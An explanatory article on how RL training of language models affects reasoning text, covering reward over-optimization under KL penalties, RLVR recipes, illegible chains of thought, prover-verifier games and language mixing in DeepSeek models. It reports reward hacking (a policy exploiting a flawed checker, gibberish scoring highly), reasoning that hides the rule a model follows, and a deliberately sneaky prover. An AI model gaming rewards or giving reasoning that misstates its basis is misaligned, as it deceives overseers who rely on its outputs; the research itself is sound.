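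Suppose scores have a heavy tail, so that a score above x occurs with probability 1/x². A score of a million then occurs about once in a trillion responses. A policy could give such responses one time in a thousand and leave everything else almost unchanged. Its average reward would rise by 1,000, but its KL distance would be only about 0.02 nats, so no ordinary penalty would prevent the change. The other 99.9% of its responses would be no better than before. If the scores instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same change would produce a KL distance of about 500 million nats.

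Kwa and colleagues proved that when a reward model's error is heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. When the error is light-tailed, the best policies become arbitrarily useful as the penalty is relaxed. The researchers used a search method to estimate the tails of existing reward models, and the results were consistent with light-tailed error. This supports the indirect version, because the penalty can work only when errors are light-tailed. They cautioned that heavy-tailed quantities are common in practice, so future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed error.

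The high scores for optimized gibberish in the previous section don't contradict that estimate. The penalty depends on how often the reference policy would, by chance, produce a response that the reward model badly misjudges, and that policy would almost never produce a 2,048-token jumble of programming terms.

### Other ways to handle an unreliable reward model

Researchers have since tried to prevent over-optimization without relying so heavily on closeness to the starting policy. In 2023 one group trained several reward models and combined their scores, a method called an ensemble. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. One uses the models' lowest score, and the other reduces the reward when the models disagree. Bukharin and colleagues' search for adversarial responses exploited the same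 kind of disagreement. If one model in the four-response example gave gibberish 3.0 and another gave it −1.0, using the lowest score would remove the problem. But if every model overrated gibberish, the ensemble would too. Dai and colleagues cite work showing that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

One method is motivated by a weakness of the KL penalty. The penalty applies to distance in every direction, so it keeps the policy within a roughly circular area around its starting point. But the region where the reward model is reliable need not be circular. Its shape depends on the preference data, and it may extend far in one direction and hardly at all in another. A strict penalty stops the policy before it reaches good responses inside the region, while a loose one lets it leave the region.

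Dai and colleagues trained a network to predict the next token in the reward model's training data, and they called a response supported if the data gave each of its tokens a probability above zero. To test this definition, they had the proxy reward model compare responses from an RLHF run with responses from the starting policy. The proxy agreed with a stronger gold model 75.91% of the time for supported responses, about as often as on ordinary test data, but only 58.10% of the time for unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on.

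The training method of Dai and colleagues gives every unsupported token the lowest possible value and leaves supported tokens alone. A KL penalty preserves any language mixing that was already in the reference policy. By contrast, under their method a mid-sentence switch into Chinese would get the lowest value if the preference data contained nothing like it, even if the starting policy often switched that way. The method would thus limit the policy's distance from text that raters have seen. They didn't test language mixing, so this is a prediction from how the method works.

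Xu and colleagues went further and removed the penalty. They continued training an existing reward model to predict the preferences in the data while giving the winners of its own best-of-n selection low scores relative to the reference policy's responses. This makes the reward model pessimistic about the responses that an optimizer would pick. On a dataset for summarizing online posts, the best-of-n winners beat human-written responses 39.2% of the time with the pessimistic reward model, compared with 32.0% with the ordinary one.

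They then trained a policy on the pessimistic model by reinforcement learning without any penalty. The policy ended up far from the dataset's text in KL distance, but it performed as well as or better than policies from leading methods that use a penalty. Because this tests a reward model with no distance limit, it helps separate the two versions of the claim. The result counts against the idea that only a distance limit can keep RLHF from going wrong, at least for short summaries. But the large distance suggests that in some respects the text did not stay like human writing.

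### A limit on size but not on direction

A KL penalty limits how much a policy changes, but the reward and the training process determine what changes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives this limit for a checker that gives 1 to accepted responses and 0 to the rest. Training that follows the exact gradient never lowers the objective, which is the acceptance rate minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. If the policy starts at the reference, where the penalty is zero, the gain in acceptance rate must always be at least as large as the penalty. The KL divergence therefore can never exceed that gain divided by β.

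If a policy starts by getting 20% of problems right and ends by getting all of them right, its final distance from its starting point is at most 0.8/β nats. This cap is 4 nats when β is 0.2 and 800 nats when β is 0.001. The actual distance can be smaller. In the four-response example with a checker, the cap is about 3 nats and the best policy is 0.86 nats away.

Moya and colleagues then used a standard inequality, under which the probability of any fixed set of responses can change by at most the square root of half the KL distance. They applied it to wrong answers that the checker accepts, but it also holds for responses in mixed languages. At a distance of 0.02 nats, the probability can change by at most 10 percentage points. From 2 nats on, the inequality allows any change, so with a cap of 800 nats it gives no useful limit on changes in style.

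The inequality also doesn't determine whether a given kind of response will become more or less common. If 10% of a reference policy's responses mix languages and the distance stays at 0.02 nats, that share might fall to about 5% or rise to about 16%. The penalty only measures departure from the reference policy's tendencies, so it doesn't distinguish improvements from changes for the worse.

### Why recipes with checkers drop the penalty

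Liu and colleagues say the penalty was originally meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, which is not a concern when a rule checks the answer. They therefore set the penalty's weight, β, to 0. This also saves the memory and computation needed for a second copy of the model, and they thought it might improve performance. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) repeats the argument and adds that the penalty may hold the policy back too much. This is the indirect version of the claim as it applies to developers, who kept the limit because of the reward model and removed the two together.

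Other recipes drop the penalty for a different reason. *DAPO* (2025), on an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that RLHF aims to improve a model's behaviour without changing it much, but learning long reasoning can change a model a great deal, so the restriction is unnecessary. *Magistral* (2025), on the reasoning models of the French company Mistral AI, reports that the policy moved a long way even with the penalty, so a copy of the reference policy wasn't worth keeping. This argument doesn't depend on the checker being accurate, and it would apply equally to changes in the model's style.

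Some developers found that the KL penalty hindered training. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on an exact-answer checker, without any KL penalty. Training was stable, and accuracy and response length rose steadily. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, adds that in their comparisons a penalty could sharply restrict growth in response length. It also describes a test by the Skywork-OR1 developers in which the penalty kept the policy so close to the reference that its score on a mathematics competition stopped improving.

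The survey shows no consensus on the penalty, however. It lists several recipes that leave it out and two, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that kept it and also improved substantially. The penalty may keep a policy near its starting point in some recipes and let it drift far in others, since the penalty's strength and the starting model differ between recipes.

*MT-R1-Zero* (2025), which trained a model to translate, has a result more relevant to style. Without the penalty, the average response first became shorter and then tended to grow. Most of the improvement in translation quality came before the growth. The penalty seems to have been limiting a feature of the writing that contributed little to the reward, as the indirect version predicts. Length is a crude measure of style, though, and a longer response can still be readable. The comparisons in the other recipes concern accuracy, length and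 stability, so they can't show whether a penalty would have kept the reasoning easier to follow.

DAPO reports that very long responses in its setting often contained gibberish and repeated words, and attributes this to how the standard algorithm averages its loss. Each response gets the same weight, so each token in a long response counts for less, and training does too little to discourage bad patterns there. DAPO gives every token the same weight instead, and reports that response length then grew in a healthier way. It treats the gibberish as a side effect of how the loss was computed, and addresses it without bringing back the KL penalty.

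Removing the penalty can also break training. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without it, and that a β of only 0.0001 prevented this. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), error rose during training when the comparison method had no penalty and the only reward came at the end of each attempt. The penalty was there for stability and measured the distance to the recent policy that had written the training responses. Developers who use a penalty with checkers now often do so to keep training from breaking down. A β large enough for that may still be much too small to preserve a writing style.

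One limit usually remains even when β is 0. PPO, the standard algorithm for RLHF, and GRPO, the variant that DeepSeek used, clip each update, which removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a set proportion at once, commonly 20%. In an example from DAPO, the incentive to raise a token's probability from 1% ends at 1.2%. But clipping measures each change from the latest policy, so it limits how fast the policy drifts, not how far. After 25 updates at that pace, the token's probability would be about 95%. The first reinforcement learning stage for DeepSeek-R1 allowed an elevenfold increase per update, because tighter limits cut off the training signal for many tokens.

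The argument for dropping the penalty also depends on the checker being right. Moya and colleagues used GRPO to train a small language model to replace a string of digits according to rules. The checker looked at only the last two digits of the output, and the prompts contained a hint with the correct last two digits and wrong digits before them. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The reward was a simple program, but optimizing it went wrong in the same way as optimizing a flawed reward model. Developers who train on tasks with weak tests might therefore still have the old reason to want a limit.

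### A reference policy that moves

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with only a weak distance penalty. With its β of 0.001, a language switch that adds 3 nats lowers the score by 0.003 points, while a correct answer adds 1. If the objective were simply reward minus penalty, the switch would raise the expected score if it increased the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.3 percentage points. GRPO rescales rewards within each group of responses to the same question, so the true figure would differ, but the penalty was small either way.

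DeepSeek weakened the limit further by replacing the reference policy with the current one every 400 steps, which reset the distance to zero each time. If training reached the best policy before each replacement, every stretch of 400 steps would multiply each response's probability by exp(r/β) again. After k stretches, the total factor would be exp(k × r/β), the same as in a single run with β divided by k. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 stretches, so its β of 0.001 would be equivalent to about 0.00004 with a fixed reference policy. This is an upper limit on the effect, because real training doesn't reach the best policy in 400 steps. In the four-response example with a reward model, a single replacement would be enough to turn the safe policy at β = 0.2 into the one that writes 99.94% gibberish.

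*DeepSeek-R1* explains that the policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that DeepSeek replaced the reference policy as a compromise between freedom to explore and stability. The paper also contrasts two ways of penalizing distance. PPO subtracts a penalty from the reward at every token, so a longer response tends to build up a larger total penalty, which can stop responses from growing. This would have worked against DeepSeek's goal of long reasoning. GRPO usually adds the penalty directly to the training loss instead, as Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), confirms. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also combines a KL penalty with regular replacement of the reference policy, to keep long training runs stable and their outputs varied.

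With a checker, replacing the reference policy would not by itself increase language mixing, because correct answers with equal rewards would stay at a ratio of 3 to 1 however often the reference was replaced. But other forces, including chance, can change style during training. Suppose one of them moved the ratio to 1 to 1 between two replacements. With a fixed reference policy, the penalty would keep pulling the ratio back towards 3 to 1 for the rest of the run. With a moving reference, as in DeepSeek's design, any shift that lasted until the next replacement would become part of the standard, so the penalty would then resist a return to clearer text as much as further drift. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) still uses a fixed reference, measuring distance from the frozen starting model throughout training.

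## What an exact-answer checker leaves free and why it changes

A checker gives the same reward to every response with the right final answer, so it doesn't favour strange writing over clear writing. If training on checkers still makes a model's reasoning stranger, the change must have another cause, and there are four candidates. One style may lead to right answers slightly more often than others, or the style may shift by chance without the reward correcting it. Training also gives credit to every word of a successful response, including useless ones. Finally, some training recipes penalise length, which favours clipped text.

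### When a habit helps a little

A checker rewards style indirectly whenever style affects accuracy. Suppose a model gets more sums right when it solves each one twice, or when it works in Chinese. Responses with that habit earn the reward more often, so training makes the habit more common, even if it makes the responses harder to follow.

A made-up example shows how much a small advantage in correctness can increase a habit's frequency. Suppose a habit appears in 1% of a model's responses, and responses with the habit are correct 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the others. Of every 1,000 responses, 10 have the habit and 6 of those are correct, while 495 of the other 990 are correct. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their existing proportions, as the best policy under a weak KL penalty does, the habit's share rises to 6 in 501, or 1.2%. Its odds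 (the number of responses with the habit divided by the number without it) grow by a factor of 60/50, or 1.2.

With a fixed reference policy, the habit becomes no more common than this, because the penalty always compares the policy with the original 1%. But suppose the developers replace the reference policy every 400 steps, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and each interval multiplies the odds by 1.2. The habit then appears in about 10% of responses after 13 intervals and about 54% after 26, the number in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run. These percentages depend heavily on the size of the advantage.

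| Success rate with the habit (50% without it) | Change in odds per interval | Share after 26 intervals, reference replaced each time | Share with a fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | × 1.2 | 54% | 1.2% |
| 55% | × 1.1 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 51% | × 1.02 | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 50% | none | 1% | 1% |
| 45% | × 0.9 | 0.07% | 0.9% |

These figures are illustrative and don't estimate what happened to DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They assume that every interval brings new problems, on which the habit succeeds 60% of the time and other responses succeed 50% of the time. If the problems stayed the same, the policy would answer them all correctly after the first interval, and the habit would have no advantage. In a real run, accuracy rises, so the gap would probably narrow. If the gap closed after 13 intervals, the habit would stay at about 10%. The example also assumes that the habit carries over from old problems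 to new ones and that nothing else affects how common it is.

The protection from a fixed reference also assumes that training can favour correct answers directly. Suppose instead that the model could improve only by adopting the habit. Moving the habit from 1% to 100% of responses gives the policy a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the reference. With β at 0.001, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's value, the penalty is 0.0046 points of reward, while the gain is about 0.1. The habit would therefore spread to nearly all responses even with a fixed reference, unless the penalty were much stronger.

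The last row of the table shows that selection also removes habits that lower accuracy, so training on a checker protects clear reasoning if clear reasoning helps a model get answers right. Commenters on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post about strange reasoning text, disagree about whether this happens. One argues that a model's writing drifts because nothing rewards it for keeping a human-like style. Another replies that strange reasoning should lose out as long as it is less efficient than English, and blames the worst examples on faulty training and on the text that models learned from before reinforcement learning. *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought* reports no real correlation between illegible reasoning and performance across many responses to the same questions. If that is also true during training, selection neither spreads such text nor removes it.

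### Chance changes that the reward doesn't correct

When two styles succeed equally often, training can still make one more common by chance, because each step uses a limited sample of responses. Suppose a quarter of a model's correct responses mix languages, and each training step reinforces eight correct responses. On average two of the eight mix languages, but in about 10% of steps none do, and in about 11% at least four do. A step with four makes mixing slightly more common, and the next step starts from that higher rate. A checker's reward doesn't reverse this change, though a pull toward a fixed reference policy can.

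Small changes of this kind add up like a random walk, so the typical distance from the starting style grows with the square root of the number of steps. A run 100 times as long moves about 10 times as far. Larger batches slow the walk. With eight correct responses per step, the share that mix languages typically varies by about 15 percentage points between steps, compared with 1.5 points when there are 800.

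A random walk has no preferred direction, so chance alone could make language mixing rarer as easily as more common. Chance can also remove a style permanently, much as a small population can lose a gene, because training can't reinforce a way of writing once it is too rare to appear in any sampled response. If clear prose and shorthand worked equally well, some runs would lose the shorthand and a few might lose the clear prose.

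Developers could tell chance from selection by repeating a training run with different random seeds. Habits that arose by chance would differ between runs, while selected habits would tend to recur. A habit that appears in many separately trained models is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though the models may have learned it from similar pretraining text.

### Credit for every token

A checker scores a response once, at the end. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the main problem this creates: one final reward supervises many tokens. In the simplest training algorithm, the update for one response is

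(reward − baseline) × sum over tokens of the gradient of log p(token | text before it)

The baseline is a typical reward, such as the average over all responses to the same question. The gradient is the change to the network that would most increase the token's probability. The first factor, the reward minus the baseline, is outside the sum, so every token in a response gets the same credit. If two of four responses to a question are correct, the baseline is 0.5, and each token gets +0.5 in a correct response and −0.5 in a wrong one. A pointless aside in a correct proof therefore gets as much credit as the key step.

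Training doesn't necessarily reinforce a phrase that often appears in successful responses. Suppose that after some sound working, a model writes "Perfect." half the time and otherwise moves straight on, and it reaches the right answer 90% of the time in both cases. Both choices get the same credit on average, so the updates cancel on average. They don't cancel exactly in a single batch, so shared credit is one source of the chance changes described above. Updates to one phrase can also affect others, because the same parameters produce many different phrases.

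Useless text is more likely to accumulate when it was once useful. For example, early in training, a model might get a type of problem right 80% of the time if it writes out the steps and 40% if it answers immediately. Training makes the steps common, but it also improves the model's ability to find the answer without them, until both methods succeed 95% of the time. Writing the steps then earns the same reward as leaving them out, so they stay. Some researchers call such text vestigial reasoning, by analogy with organs that have lost their function.

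Vestigial steps, which the answer no longer depends on, are especially free to drift. They can become vague, clipped or unreadable without lowering the reward, whereas garbling a step the answer still depends on may produce a wrong answer and lose reward.

A model's reasoning can leave out the rule it has learned to follow. In *Do models say what they learn?*, researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter chat model to follow simple hidden rules for loan applications, such as approving every Canadian applicant. The model learned to decide entirely by nationality or another single attribute, but it rarely mentioned that attribute in its reasoning. The researchers present the work as unfinished, and it concerns whether reasoning is true rather than whether it is readable.

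In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model uses its reasoning and whether another reader could use it. To measure causal importance, they cut the reasoning off at each token in turn and made the model answer immediately. The score is near 0 if the model is already as likely to give its final answer after ten words as after the whole text. To measure sufficiency, they removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another language model, once with the question and once without. The reasoning is sufficient if the second model gives the same answer both times.

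The researchers trained small instruction-tuned models on 40 types of puzzle, and a rule-based program scored only the answers. For their main model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, causal importance fell on 19 types and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 types, causal importance ended below 0.1, so the model's reasoning had almost no effect on its answer. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

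Yu and colleagues trained the same model to answer without reasoning to see whether the reasoning was needed. On puzzles where both measures had ended low, the two versions' accuracy differed by only about 5 points on average. On the others, the version that wrote out its reasoning did 18 points better. This fits the idea of vestigial reasoning, although some of the reasoning may never have been useful.

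The text that scored badly was vague rather than strange. On one task, the model had to apply a series of operations to a grid of numbers. Its accuracy improved while its reasoning shrank to a general plan that left out the intermediate grids. A person could easily read such a plan but couldn't use it to check the answer. The sufficiency of the reasoning before training had a correlation of 0.62 with its sufficiency afterwards. This gives some support to the rival explanation that a run's starting text determines much of its later style.

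A small amount of imitation before reinforcement learning can strongly affect what a checker later reinforces. Yu and colleagues took eight types of puzzle with scores close to zero and, before reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the model on worked reasoning from a stronger model, with the final answers left out. Without this step, sufficiency fell below 0.1. It reached 0.45 to 0.5 with two to eight examples and about 0.65 with 64. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% with no examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets.

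They also tried adding each measure to the reward, which raised both without lowering accuracy. That remedy may not be reliable. In *CRoS* (2026), training with a causal-importance reward reduced the share of informative reasoning steps to 31%, compared with 52% for a reward on the answer alone. The average length fell from 1,890 tokens to 316. This is probably because a model can earn the reward by putting little useful information in its reasoning and guessing the answer. Cutting the reasoning anywhere then tends to change the guess, which counts as causal importance.

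### Charges for length

A length penalty affects style more directly, because it makes style part of the reward. Suppose a recipe subtracts 0.0001 from the reward for each token. Dropping 300 articles, pronouns and connecting words from a 2,000-token response reduces the penalty by 0.03, so the shorter version earns more if it lowers accuracy by less than 3 percentage points. The dropped words may be the ones that show a reader how one step leads to the next.

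A hard limit on length has a similar effect without an explicit length penalty. A response that reaches the limit before giving its answer gets no reward, so on long problems the policy benefits from saying the same thing in fewer tokens. Length pressure can also favour mixing languages, since some ideas take fewer tokens in one language than in another. Whether mixing saves tokens depends on how the model's tokenizer splits text in each language.

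Pressure to save words probably doesn't explain all strange reasoning. It fits dropped articles better than the repeated words that DAPO found in very long responses. *Some evidence against the idea strange CoT stems from incentives*, an informal post, reports a small experiment comparing Qwen models and argues that compression doesn't cause the odd language. The post is weak evidence on its own, since its author describes it as quick thoughts. However, an experiment with maths problems shows that reinforcement learning can also produce unreadable text while responses are getting longer.

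### Correct answers that people can't check

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest published test of how training on a checker affects readability. The OpenAI team took a model from the GPT-4 family, which they had lightly fine-tuned on mathematics that included human-written proofs, and trained it on grade-school maths problems with a program that checked only the final answer. The model became highly accurate. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each question in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right.

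The researchers then gave contractors 45 seconds to decide whether a given solution was correct. The contractors did this reliably with solutions from the starting model, but they were slower and less accurate with solutions from 3,000 and 7,000 steps into training. The drop was largest on questions that the model often got wrong, where checking matters most. Part of the early drop may have come from solutions being longer rather than stranger, since the contractors had only 45 seconds to read each one.

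This experiment also tests the indirect version of the claim, that a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model is enough to keep text human-like whatever the reward. Kirchner and colleagues used such a penalty, with a coefficient taken from the default settings for ChatGPT's post-training. The solutions still became less readable, which suggests that a penalty of the strength used in RLHF doesn't preserve readability by itself. The comparison is imperfect, because the same coefficient restrains a policy less when the rewards are larger, and a checker's rewards may be on a different scale from a reward model's. A much stronger penalty might have kept the solutions readable, but it would probably have reduced accuracy.

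The early behaviour looks like selection. Solving a problem in several ways probably helps a model catch mistakes, so that habit would earn more reward. The later unintelligible text is harder to explain. It could have helped accuracy, or it could have spread by chance because the checker didn't reward clear writing. Kirchner and colleagues didn't test these possibilities separately. A length penalty can't be the cause because their reward had none, though the solutions did eventually reach the maximum length, and accuracy then fell sharply.

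The researchers' remedy is a game between two models, a prover that writes solutions and a much smaller verifier that predicts whether each solution is correct. The researchers instruct the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover earns reward for wrong solutions that convince it. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, including the deceptive ones. The verifier gets better at catching errors, so the helpful prover has to write solutions that a weak model can check.

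Human contractors could check the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the starting model's and correct far more often. They were still less accurate than those of the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. They think they may have overestimated it, because a model could reason in any style and then write a separate, readable explanation.

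The verifier is a learned reward model trained on answer checks instead of human preferences. It kept the text readable to people who had never rated anything for its training. This supports part of the direct version of the claim, that a learned model can hold text close to what people can follow, but the result depended heavily on training details such as the verifier's size. Training went similarly with verifiers between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's size (measured by the computation used in pretraining). A verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size made training unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility. A verifier as large as the prover allowed high accuracy but poor legibility, perhaps because it could follow solutions that people couldn't.

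The researchers also dropped the two roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, which is closer to ordinary RLHF, where the reward model's score is the whole reward. The prover over-optimized, and each round continued until fewer than 20% of its training answers were correct. The verifiers became harder to fool over successive rounds, but the contractors' accuracy didn't change significantly. The accuracy result is weak evidence because it came from a pilot study with design flaws. Still, the readable solutions came from a learned verifier combined with a check on the answer. The experiment used one set of easy problems, and results might differ on harder mathematics or code.

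### Negotiators that stopped using human language

Researchers saw an outcome reward pull language away from human usage well before today's reasoning models. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained small neural networks to bargain over books, hats and balls. Each network was given its own values for the items but not the other's, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed on a split. The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 dialogues between people, then trained by reinforcement learning with the points they won as the reward. When the researchers updated both networks during reinforcement learning, the networks' language diverged from human language.

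A likely explanation is that each agent's messages only had to get a good deal from the other agent, which was also changing, so the pair could settle on any usage that worked between them.

The researchers therefore froze one agent after it had learned only from human dialogues, and the other agent had to write messages that worked on it. After every four reinforcement learning updates, they also made one update that trained the learning agent to imitate human dialogues. With both measures, the learning agent won 7.1 points on average and the frozen one won 4.2, and nearly all of the learning agent's new sentences were fluent English when read on their own. Because the researchers used the two measures together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

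The agent still moved slightly away from the human dialogues. Its perplexity on human-written messages was 5.86, about 7% higher than the 5.47 of the agent trained only by imitation, which means it predicted them less well. Lewis and colleagues point out that this might reflect a different bargaining strategy instead of worse language. On a second test, which ranked the message a person had sent among 2,083 possible ones, the agent did very slightly better than the imitation-only agent, with an average rank of 517.6 against 521.8.

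Training on a checker resembles the version with two changing agents more than the version that worked. One network writes the reasoning and then uses it to produce the answer, and both abilities change together during training. If the network starts to use a word in an odd sense and also learns to interpret it that way, the answer can still be right, and no frozen reader has to understand the reasoning. But a modern model starts from far more human text than those negotiators did, which may make it less likely to drift from ordinary language.

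### Training on checkers changes few tokens

Several studies have compared models before and after RLVR and found small differences. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared the trained and base models' next-token probabilities at each position in responses the trained models had written. The probabilities were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and at more than 98% for one trained with SimpleRL, a more restrictive recipe.

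The few changed positions accounted for most of the benefit. Taking a small fraction of tokens from the trained model while the base model wrote the rest produced much of the improvement in accuracy. Putting a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the trained model's responses lowered accuracy to the base model's level. At the changed positions, training mostly shifted probability among tokens that the base model already considered likely.

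Supervised fine-tuning changed far more positions, which fits an earlier comparison in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025). They trained a 14-billion-parameter base model on the same maths problems in two ways, by imitating a stronger model's solutions and by reinforcement learning on correct answers. The model trained by reinforcement learning stayed closer to the base model in its token probabilities and, on average, in its internal representations. The words whose ranking changed most under reinforcement learning were largely logical connectives, such as "But" and "So", whereas imitation also changed many words unrelated to the task.

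Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, arguing that RLVR models only use reasoning their base models could already produce. They gave each model many attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models did better with many. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base models also assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' reasoning, which suggests that training made some existing ways of reasoning more common without creating new ones.

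These results count against the idea that training on a checker quickly produces a private language. They also show that drift isn't automatic, since most of a model's token choices may hardly change even without a KL penalty. But the results are compatible with the reports of strange text, partly because they measure the share of positions that change. A 2,000-token text with 98% of positions unchanged could still contain 40 altered choices, and one odd word in every 50 is enough to make a page look strange.

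Comparing one token at a time can also hide a change that readers would notice. Suppose a model writes a 30-token sentence in Chinese partway through its working in English. The base model may give the switch a very low probability, but once the first Chinese words are there, it gives the rest of the sentence ordinary probabilities, because it learned to continue Chinese text in Chinese. The comparison would show a change at one or two tokens and almost none at the other 28 or so.

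The range of text a base model can produce also doesn't match readable human writing. Yue and colleagues note that base models often give unformatted or nonsensical responses when they have no examples to follow. In the illustration above, the habit that grows from 1% to 54% of responses was already present in the base model. It would appear at least once in 128 base-model responses about 72% of the time, so checking whether the base model could have produced a response would reveal nothing new, even though someone reading the trained model's responses would see a large change.

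Distance from the base model is a poor guide to how strange a model's text is. Huan and colleagues' fine-tuned model moved further from its base because it learned the style of another model's solutions, which may be readable.

The length of training probably matters too. One of the coding models that Yue and colleagues tested had trained for 832 steps, less than a tenth as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and the solutions in Kirchner and colleagues' study became unintelligible only late in training. It takes many steps for selection to make a rare habit common or for chance to change a style much. To detect either effect, researchers would have to count how often a habit appears in the full responses of models saved at successive points in a long run.

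## Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero and similar models

Language mixing is the easiest kind of drift to count, because a program can tell Chinese characters from Latin letters. Several groups have counted it and found that training with automated checkers can make it more common. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model that drew attention to the problem, mixed languages fairly rarely in the main published count.

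### What DeepSeek reported

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo and colleagues didn't report how often DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. They wrote that the base model's data "might be the cause" when nothing rewarded the model for keeping to one language. That explains which two languages the model mixed, but not any increase in mixing during training, since the data stayed the same throughout.

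To make the first examples for DeepSeek-R1's supervised fine-tuning, DeepSeek sampled several DeepSeek-R1-Zero solutions to each problem at a temperature of 1, discarded those that mixed languages, and had DeepSeek-V3 translate the remaining reasoning into the language of the question. It filtered out mixed-language reasoning again when building a larger set of about 800,000 examples. Language mixing still came back during the final stage of reinforcement learning, particularly when the prompts were in several languages.

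Guo and colleagues also ran a small test from a fixed starting model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned from DeepSeek's reasoning examples. As they continued reinforcement learning, the model's language consistency gradually got worse without a reward for keeping to one language, but stayed stable when they added that reward. This is better evidence than the remark about DeepSeek-R1-Zero because it follows one model over time.

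### Counting switches at each stage of training

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, compared models at different stages of training on English and Chinese versions of MATH500, a set of 500 school and early university maths problems. A program removed formulas, digits, Greek letters, single letters, function names such as "sin", and short runs of capitals such as "ABC". It then split the remaining text into runs of Chinese characters and runs of English letters, and counted a switch wherever one followed the other.

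Under this rule, one English word in a Chinese sentence counts as two switches, one in each direction. A Chinese solution counts as mixed even if its only English is the heading "Final Answer", and Li and colleagues found that models did write such headings in English. The rule can't detect switches into Russian or Arabic.

The table gives their results for Chinese prompts. The lengths come from responses cut off at 4,096 tokens.

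| Model | Training after pretraining | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1,041 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF | 8.8% | 0.36 | 672 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Includes RLVR | 77.4% | 7.22 | 1,580 |
| QwQ-32B | Includes RLVR | 29.2% | 6.20 | 3,420 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | None | 32.2% | 9.95 | 1,556 |
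| DeepSeek-V3 | Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF | 8.4% | 0.39 | 1,441 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR only | 10.9% | 0.21 | 1,863 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Supervised fine-tuning, RLVR, a language reward and preference reward models | 27.1% | 4.39 | 2,413 |

English prompts produced almost no mixing. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the highest share, 4.2%, and no other model exceeded 0.6%, or three of 500 problems. So when the models mixed languages, they mostly switched from Chinese into English.

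Li and colleagues read the table as support for the usual account, in which supervised fine-tuning and RLHF suppress mixing and training on checkers removes the pressure. The Qwen models fit this account well. Mixing fell from 14.8% to 8.8% after supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and was far higher in both QwQ models. But the table doesn't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so the fall can't be credited to reward models. Imitating single-language examples during fine-tuning might have been enough to cause it.

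### Why DeepSeek-R1-Zero doesn't fit

DeepSeek-R1-Zero should be the clearest case, because checkers supplied nearly all of its reward and it had no supervised fine-tuning. Yet it switched languages on 10.9% of the Chinese problems, about 12 problems more than DeepSeek-V3, a difference small enough to be chance. Both models were trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which switched on 32.2% of the problems. Taken literally, these figures mean that training on checkers reduced mixing by two thirds. Li and colleagues set the base model's figure aside because it often rambled irrelevantly and failed to stop. That is reasonable, but it leaves no usable figure for how much the model mixed languages before it was trained into DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

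DeepSeek-R1 also fits poorly with the idea that learned reward models keep text human-like. DeepSeek trained it with a language reward and preference reward models, yet it mixed languages on two and a half times as many problems as DeepSeek-R1-Zero. When it mixed languages, it switched about 16 times per response, compared with about twice for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

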